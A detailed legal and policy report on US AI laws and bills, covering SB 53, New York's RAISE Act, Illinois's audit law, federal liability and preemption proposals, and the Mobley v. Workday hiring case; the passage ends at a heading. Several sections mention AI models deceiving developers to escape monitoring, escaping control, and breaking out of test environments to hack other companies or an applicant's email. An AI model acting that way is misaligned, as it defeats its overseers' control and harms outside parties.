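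A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards when it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets out in writing to the office, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

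The public doesn't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of the internal assessments, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential reports to the state. Developers also don't have to produce a release report for a model they use only internally, because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Outsiders might not know that such a model exists.

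Some incidents inside a lab are reportable even if nobody is hurt. The lab must tell the state if a model deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab may not have to report a theft when it happens.

### What SB 53's opponents got

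Official documents rarely explain why lawmakers changed a definition. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that SB 53 "has since been narrowed in several significant ways" in order "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers had:

- raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- excluded foundation models below the compute threshold;
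- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- taken away the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

An earlier round of amendments had added the revenue test to the bill, with a threshold of $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained then that this threshold would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Start-ups below it were already exempt from the heavier duties, so the later increase to $500 million helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

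The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The committee did not record which of them wanted the $500 million figure, so the change is not attributed to any one group, but there is unusually good evidence that the opponents together caused the narrowing.

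Anthropic supported SB 53, alongside labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The new law included several of the company's requests that Wiener had not met in August 2024. Labs have 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had proposed. Contractors no longer have whistleblower protection under the act, and harm from lawful federal activity does not count as catastrophic risk, which resembles the exclusion Anthropic had wanted for military and intelligence operations. The basic design is also close to Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Labs publish plans whose content the state does not set, and they face penalties for breaking them or making false statements. SB 53 leaves out the third part of that proposal, shared liability after a catastrophe.

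This is the direction Anthropic asked for, but it does not prove that Anthropic wrote the design, since the expert group's report came in between and opponents wanted some of the same changes. Anthropic was also one of several labs that already published such plans voluntarily, so the new duties were a smaller burden for it than for a lab without one.

### New York adopts California's test

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version had both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its definition was much like SB 1047's, but without the rule on fine-tuning costs.

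Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the text with that of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that "large frontier developer" now depends on revenue instead of compute. The threshold is $500 million, as in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

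The amended act replaced a test based on what a company spends on training with one based on its revenue. Suppose two labs each spend $300 million on training a frontier model. One sells $600 million of services a year, while the other has no product yet and is funded by investors. Both would have had the full duties under the version that the legislature passed, but only the first has them under the amended act, even though the second may have built the more dangerous model.

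Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after the technology industry applied pressure and the bill's sponsors sought stronger safeguards. Without a document showing who asked for the revenue test, this report does not attribute it to anyone. The $500 million figure was already law in California, where opponents had helped to raise it, and Hochul's stated aim of aligning the two laws would be enough to explain why New York adopted it.

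New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and enforce parts of it. The department also has broad power to make rules, so it can fill in details that California left to the labs.

Hochul's memorandum also addresses incidents involving a frontier model that an unaffiliated company has modified, a problem that SB 53 leaves open. According to a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original lab's report may describe the limits of what the lab knows. This implies that the lab may still have to report such incidents, but doesn't have to investigate a system it can't see.

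### Illinois brings back the auditors

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the same two levels as in California: a compute threshold for frontier models, and revenue of more than $500 million for large frontier developers.

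The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. The audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

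An auditor can discover that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run, which an outsider could not learn from the published framework. But if the framework promises few tests, a lab can pass the audit without being especially safe. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether a lab had taken reasonable care. Anthropic worried in 2024 that the ambiguity of that task would distract auditors from the core of safety. Illinois chose the narrower task of checking a lab against its own framework, which is easier to do consistently but depends more on what the lab writes.

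There is less evidence about who supported the Illinois bill. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, an automated news summary, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters. Trade groups criticised the bill over liability, the lack of standards and the effect on open-source work. If the summary is right, OpenAI supported the kind of state law in Illinois in 2026 that it had told California in 2024 to leave to Congress. Labs may also prefer three similar laws to three different ones. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, described the laws as together creating a state-driven national standard.

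| Law | Company test for the heavier duties | Outside audits | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | None beyond the cost of training | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% |
| California's SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Revenue over $500 million | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
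| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue over $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois penalties follow New York's. Illinois also requires labs to report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline Anthropic had considered too short in SB 1047.

### Who falls outside

These laws impose no duties on a company that deploys a lab's frontier model. An electricity company that let a model control part of the grid would have none, even if it ignored the lab's warnings. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. SIIA's complaint about the value chain therefore applies to these laws as it did to SB 1047, although a lab now risks much less from a customer's mistake because the laws create no new liability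 for the harm itself.

Fine-tuners also nearly always fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier developer. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for them, but under SB 53 a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier model, however, counts the original training and later changes together. A start-up that removes the safeguards from an openly published frontier model can therefore produce a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The original lab must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is unclear from the act whether the altered copy is still one of them.

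Companies that train efficiently can also stay below the threshold. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of SB 53's threshold. The model's maker has no duties under the act, however capable the model is. The definition also doesn't mention the computation used for a "teacher" model, the same weakness that Slaughter and May found in the EU's approach.

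### Whether compute still tracks capability

In 2025 the Assembly committee defended the threshold by arguing that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning the use of more resources for training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those that took the most computation. But because developers learn to get the same results with less, a legislature can infer little from this about a cheaper model released a year later. The California legislature accepted part of this objection in SB 53's findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

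A fixed threshold also covers more companies as training runs grow. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computation used to train models was increasing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run took 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. The revenue test exempts small companies that cross the threshold this way from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a small company whose model really is at the frontier.

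Supporters can answer that a compute threshold only has to select the labs that must look for danger, not to measure the danger itself. SB 53 then requires the large ones to assess what their models can do. A company can also estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Anthropic said in 2024 that a threshold based on development resources covers the large labs and mostly exempts smaller ones.

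These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter, but weaker reasons to use it alone, since a lab below the threshold never has to run the tests that might show it should be covered. Revenue is an even worse guide to danger, and the main justification for using it is that a company with $500 million in revenue can afford the paperwork. A law could also cover models that score above some level on tests of dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to run those tests on models whose developers had no duty to run them.

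By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute meets both criteria better than tests of capability do. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, because opponents of SB 53 got the attorney general's power to adjust the scope removed.

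### What the rejected applicant gets

In the hiring example, if the lab trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $2 billion in revenue, it is a large frontier developer under California's law. The software firm's fine-tuning uses far fewer operations than the threshold, so the firm has no role under the law. The employer has no role either.

The lab must publish its framework, report on the model's release and assess catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition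 does not cover a model that marks down mothers for gaps in their work history, even if it does so to a million applicants.

The applicant therefore has no right under SB 53 to a notice, an explanation or compensation. The act's ban on false statements would not apply if the lab falsely advertised its model as free of bias, because the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. An employee of the lab who discovered the bias would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

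The release report might indirectly help a job applicant in Colorado. It is public and must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the lab listed recruitment among those uses, the applicant could cite the report as evidence that the lab intended its model for hiring, which is one of the facts that can make a company a developer under Colorado law.

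## Bills in Congress: liability for a model's actions, and whether states may write their own definitions

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois create no new liability for harm that a model causes. Some members of Congress want to create that liability. Others have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI developers, which would also suspend the states' definitions of a developer. By 5 December 2026 neither effort had produced a law.

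### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the bill would classify AI as a product and make developers and deployers liable. Product liability lets someone hurt by a faulty ladder sue the manufacturer, even if a neighbour bought it. American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product, and the bill would settle the question for AI.

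Under the bill, a developer is broadly a company that makes an AI system or substantially modifies one, and a deployer is a company that uses or operates one. The developer bears most of the risk. A victim could sue it for careless design, for failing to warn of a danger, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for supplying something unreasonably dangerous. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it causes harm by substantially modifying the system or by deliberately using it contrary to its intended use.

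In the hiring example, the software firm is the developer, and an employer that uses the tool as sold is only a deployer. An employer that knowingly broke a chat assistant's terms of use to rank applicants could be liable as a developer. Article 25 of the EU Act has a similar effect, but it gives the employer a list of compliance duties, while the bill would expose the employer to claims for damages.

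The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would apply product liability to frontier AI systems. The bill treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the system. It also authorises joint and several liability along the value chain, which Colorado's negotiators failed to agree on in 2025. A lab would probably argue that the software firm's fine-tuning was a substantial alteration, so the definition of that term would again determine who pays.

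### Three proposals for frontier developers

Three proposals from late 2026 focus on the makers of frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, and find that all three have a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones.

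| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Latest step | Summary of the revised bill, 19 November | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| What a developer must accept | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
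| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the labs |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, sorted frontier developers into tiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A developer counted as large if it had gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of qualifying spending. For a very large developer, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also had the duties of the tiers below.

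These tests cover different companies from California's. A lab that has trained a frontier model and has $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in qualifying spending would be a large developer under the July version but not in California, where revenue alone counts. The reverse would be true of a frontier lab with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in qualifying spending. The July test is better at identifying labs that investors are funding to build very capable models. But a lab with no revenue would still have escaped the higher tiers, however much it spent.

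The MONITOR Act would make a developer something like a licence applicant. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles advanced models.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer's duties would begin before anyone outside the company could use its model, because government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

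### Liability for what nobody intended

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is nearly the opposite of Colorado's rule, under which a developer shares liability for discrimination only if the deployer used the product for a purpose the developer intended or sold it for.

Suppose a lab is testing a model's hacking skills and the model breaks into an outside company's network. An intended-use limit would protect the lab, because it didn't intend the break-in. Under the SAFE AI Act, that lack of intention is part of what makes the lab liable. Jacobs had such cases in mind when she announced the bill's outline, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline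 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The roles of developer and deployer do little to help the victim in such a case, because the lab was running its own model and had no customer.

The rule would also make disclaimers less useful than they are under Article 25 or Colorado's law. If the test is whether the action was unintended, a ban on hacking in the terms of use only helps the victim prove that the hacking was unintended.

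How the rule would apply to the applicant in the hiring example is less clear. She has no contract with the lab, and nobody intended the model to mark down mothers. But the employer asked the model to rank her, so a court might treat the result as a biased output rather than an action against her. She would have a much stronger claim if the model broke into her email account to look for more information.

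The best argument for the rule is that the victim of a break-in never agreed to any terms and can't inspect the model, while the developer trained it, tested it and chose to run or release it. The main argument against it is that a customer often decides which passwords and tools a model gets and whether anyone supervises it. If the developer always pays, the customer has less reason to be careful. Legislators could instead divide damages by fault, as Colorado does, or let the victim sue either company.

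If victims had to prove that the developer was careless, a lab that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing for an accident. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would remove that requirement for catastrophic harm by imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A lab could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill also has a broader ban on indemnities than Colorado's. It would void contracts that make others indemnify the lab, according to the institute's one-page summary.

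Trahan has put liability in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). These proposals reverse a trend in the states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators responded to the fight over SB 1047 with bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability.

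### What labs and campaigners have asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that it supported liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", meaning no general exemption. But the blueprint stated this as a single principle, without a workable standard. A lab that endorses liability in those terms concedes little, because it can still oppose any particular definition of who is liable and for what.

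Anthropic went further and circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have checked the labs, and the labs could have paid them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The federal law would have overridden some state AI laws.

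Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June. Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft's thresholds resemble those in California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, and the July FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The shared figures therefore aren't evidence that any later bill copied Anthropic.

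Safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media also signed. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The SAFE AI Act meets all three requests, if government evaluators count as independent. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards but still counts as movement toward what the groups asked for. Beyer said he was still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders".

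As of 5 December, labs and trade associations had only had three days to respond to the SAFE AI Act's draft text. The July FRONTIER Act drew more comment. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for relying on a competitive market of verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would instead give much of the verifiers' work to government staff.

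### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal law that preempts state AI laws would determine whether state definitions of developer and deployer still have any effect.

| Attempt | Effect on state role definitions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would have suspended most state rules on AI, for developers and deployers alike | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
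| Renewed Republican attempt, November 2025 | Would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws | Not enacted |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it directs federal lawyers to challenge state laws | No power to repeal a state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year override of state laws on AI development | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would have overridden new state laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | Trahan has revised it without the override |
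| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would have overridden state AI laws | Not enacted |

The moratorium began in the House's 2025 budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators tried to save it by making compliance a condition of federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described the second attempt that November, but Congress passed its annual defence bill without the moratorium.

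President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 Act in particular. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, so Colorado's definitions stood until the state's legislature replaced them.

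The most carefully drafted attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Its override of state laws would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would not have applied after deployment or to laws of general applicability, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but it could have displaced the frontier laws in all three states. Colorado's duties on deployers would probably have survived. Its documentation duties on developers would have been harder to classify, because they apply to the company that builds a product but are meant to inform the company that uses it.

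Replacing a state definition with a narrower federal one can leave a company with no duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $10 million that trained a frontier model must report serious incidents to California. It would not have been a frontier developer under the draft, and the draft's override of state law could have freed it from California's requirements. The draft's definition of an incident also left out a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring, which California requires labs to report in some cases. But the definition was broader than state law in not requiring an incident to cause actual harm.

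After criticism of the override, the July FRONTIER Act narrowed it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, said states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for giving AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

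### One national law or a federal minimum

Supporters of a single national law argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't train a different one for each state. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the July FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". The policy analyst Dean Ball drafted a statute on the same principle. He argues in it that differing state rules on how developers design, train and release models are especially hard on start-ups and open-source projects. His draft would set national rules for developers and leave states to regulate how models are used and deployed.

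That division is appealing, but it depends on the roles being easy to separate. Under Ball's draft, a company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer. The software firm in the hiring example could therefore be a developer under national rules while selling a tool for a use that Colorado regulates. A court would have to decide whether Colorado's documentation duty regulates development or use, and the firm would have a strong reason to argue that it regulates development.

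Opponents mostly accept the need for a federal law but object to losing state laws in exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override state laws. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Gizmodo that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, among other harms. It would not have helped the applicant in the hiring example. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI sensibly proposed that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted by ArcaMax).

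State officials of both parties have resisted federal limits on state AI laws. Forty attorneys general urged Congress to reject the 2025 moratorium, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed his own AI bill of rights. Legislatures have also kept passing laws. Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois enacted theirs after the executive order, and Illinois did so a month after the draft that could have suspended its law. Federal pressure still had some effect on hiring bills in several states.

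The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier developers than for companies that sell hiring tools, because the three states with frontier laws already use nearly the same definition. Hiring laws such as Colorado's and Connecticut's differ more, and the frontier bills in Congress would not harmonise them.

All three proposals now leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Under such a law, a company could be a developer in Colorado, a large frontier developer in California and something else in Washington, and would have to comply with all three sets of rules. Nobody has established why Trahan dropped the override from the FRONTIER Act. Safety groups had asked for the change, but Obernolte, who led the July version, is also no longer formally a sponsor.

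None of the bills is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including the AI LEAD Act and the July FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the prospects of bills that leave state laws alone, although President Trump could still veto them. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

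## Mobley v. Workday: a court looks past the label

While Congress debates who should be liable for AI, a federal court in San Francisco is hearing a case under anti-discrimination laws that don't mention AI, developers or deployers. The laws apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, so Judge Rita Lin has had to work out whether a company that sells hiring software can be any of these.

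### Mobley's claim and Workday's defence

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m. Workday objected that he had never disclosed his race or age, but his CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college.

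Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, but not the employers. Workday responded that it supplies software and its customers decide whom to hire. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. One gap she found, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), was that he hadn't alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Much of the later case has depended on that distinction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting his second complaint, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

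### Why Workday could be an agent but not an employment agency

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the second complaint in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

She rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency. The statutes define an agency as a business that regularly "procures" employees for employers, and she read "procures" to mean finding them. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply, so Workday was screening existing applicants rather than finding employees.

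The theory that Workday is an agent survived, for these reasons:

1. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination at work all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.
2. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have held agents liable in their own right when an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to them. One such agent was a pension administrator that used mortality tables under which men received more than women.
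3. Rejecting applicants is a traditional employer's function, whether a person or a program does it.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated this function to Workday's tools. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no human had made them.

Judge Lin also explained which software companies fall outside this theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose email service the employer uses to send the rejections.

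Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin replied that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the text of the statutes contradicted it. She also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. They agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this, so if it didn't know, nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent. Workday, which was helping to draft state AI bills at the time, wanted the court to leave the problem to legislators. Judge Lin answered that Congress had already dealt with it by including agents in the statutes.

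The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects is not the same as intending them. He may bring the claim back if he finds evidence of intent. The court let him proceed with his claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

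In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim in a collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who opt in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

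Workday said nobody could belong to this group because its software does not recommend anyone. But it had told Mobley's lawyers that a feature called Candidate Skills Match rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision. Workday also warned that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period. That figure includes applications that no AI feature scored, so it isn't an estimate of the group's size.

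In July 2025 the judge extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had acquired. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

Several rulings followed in 2026:

- **6 March.** Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported.
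- **29 May.** A magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
- **22 June.** Judge Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).
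- **July.** Law360 reported on 6 July that she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling.

The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, called Workday's arguments in March "sketchy" and thought the ruling changed little. She may be too dismissive of the argument about applicants, since Workday had cited two federal appeals courts outside California that accepted it. If the appeals court that covers California agrees with those courts, the federal age claims will fail, and the collective action will fail with them. The race, sex and disability claims would not depend on that point.

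BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked in September for permission to bring class actions as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. Workday added that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

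The missing evidence of scoring is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because anyone the AI did not score is outside the group. The comparison of employers is a weaker argument against them. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so a biased tool would change how often older people fail rather than how employers tell them. But the plaintiffs have not produced failure rates by age either. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not record it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

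| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, according to this trial court, whose rulings don't bind other courts |
| Did employers delegate screening to Workday's AI? | Alleged, and disputed by Workday |
| Do the tools disadvantage Black, female, older or disabled applicants? | Alleged, and denied by Workday |
| Can job applicants bring disparate-impact claims about age? | Yes, but Workday can appeal at the end of the case |
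| Can more than 15,000 people pursue the age claim together? | Provisionally, until Judge Lin rules on Workday's motion |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed in 2024 |

### What the vendor did, or what it meant the tool for

Judge Lin's test depends on the function the vendor's product performs for the employer. The AI statutes define roles by what a company built or modified, and most also by the use it intended. Workday would have a role under either test because it sells hiring software that allegedly helps choose applicants.

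The tests differ more over tools that only inform a recruiter. Workday's preferred "controlling factor" wording might not cover a rating of "low". In the federal case, the rating matters if it is part of the selection process, however much weight each employer gives it. A disclaimer is also less useful to the vendor under the federal test, because Judge Lin cited Workday's advertising as evidence of what the software does. If Workday deleted the sentence about moving candidates forward, the plaintiffs would lose a piece of evidence, but the software would still do the same thing.

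The functional test therefore reaches further on the issue that matters most for a vendor of hiring tools, its liability to the applicants it screens out. Those applicants can sue the vendor themselves, without proving that it knew about the bias or intended it. Neither Colorado's 2026 law nor Connecticut's gives them a new right to sue. The vendor can still defend itself, for example by proving under the law on race and sex discrimination that a criterion is job-related and necessary.

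In other ways the statutes reach further. The maker of a tool that filters applicants only by criteria the employer chose falls outside the agency theory, but it could still be a developer in Colorado if it sells the tool for hiring. The statutes also impose duties before anyone is harmed, whereas an anti-discrimination suit comes afterwards, and the vendor may hold the best evidence. Workday told reporters in June that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, less than a month after the magistrate judge let it withhold the data from the plaintiffs. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk hiring tool will have to document its testing for regulators, although rejected applicants won't necessarily see the results.

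### Whether the test could reach the lab

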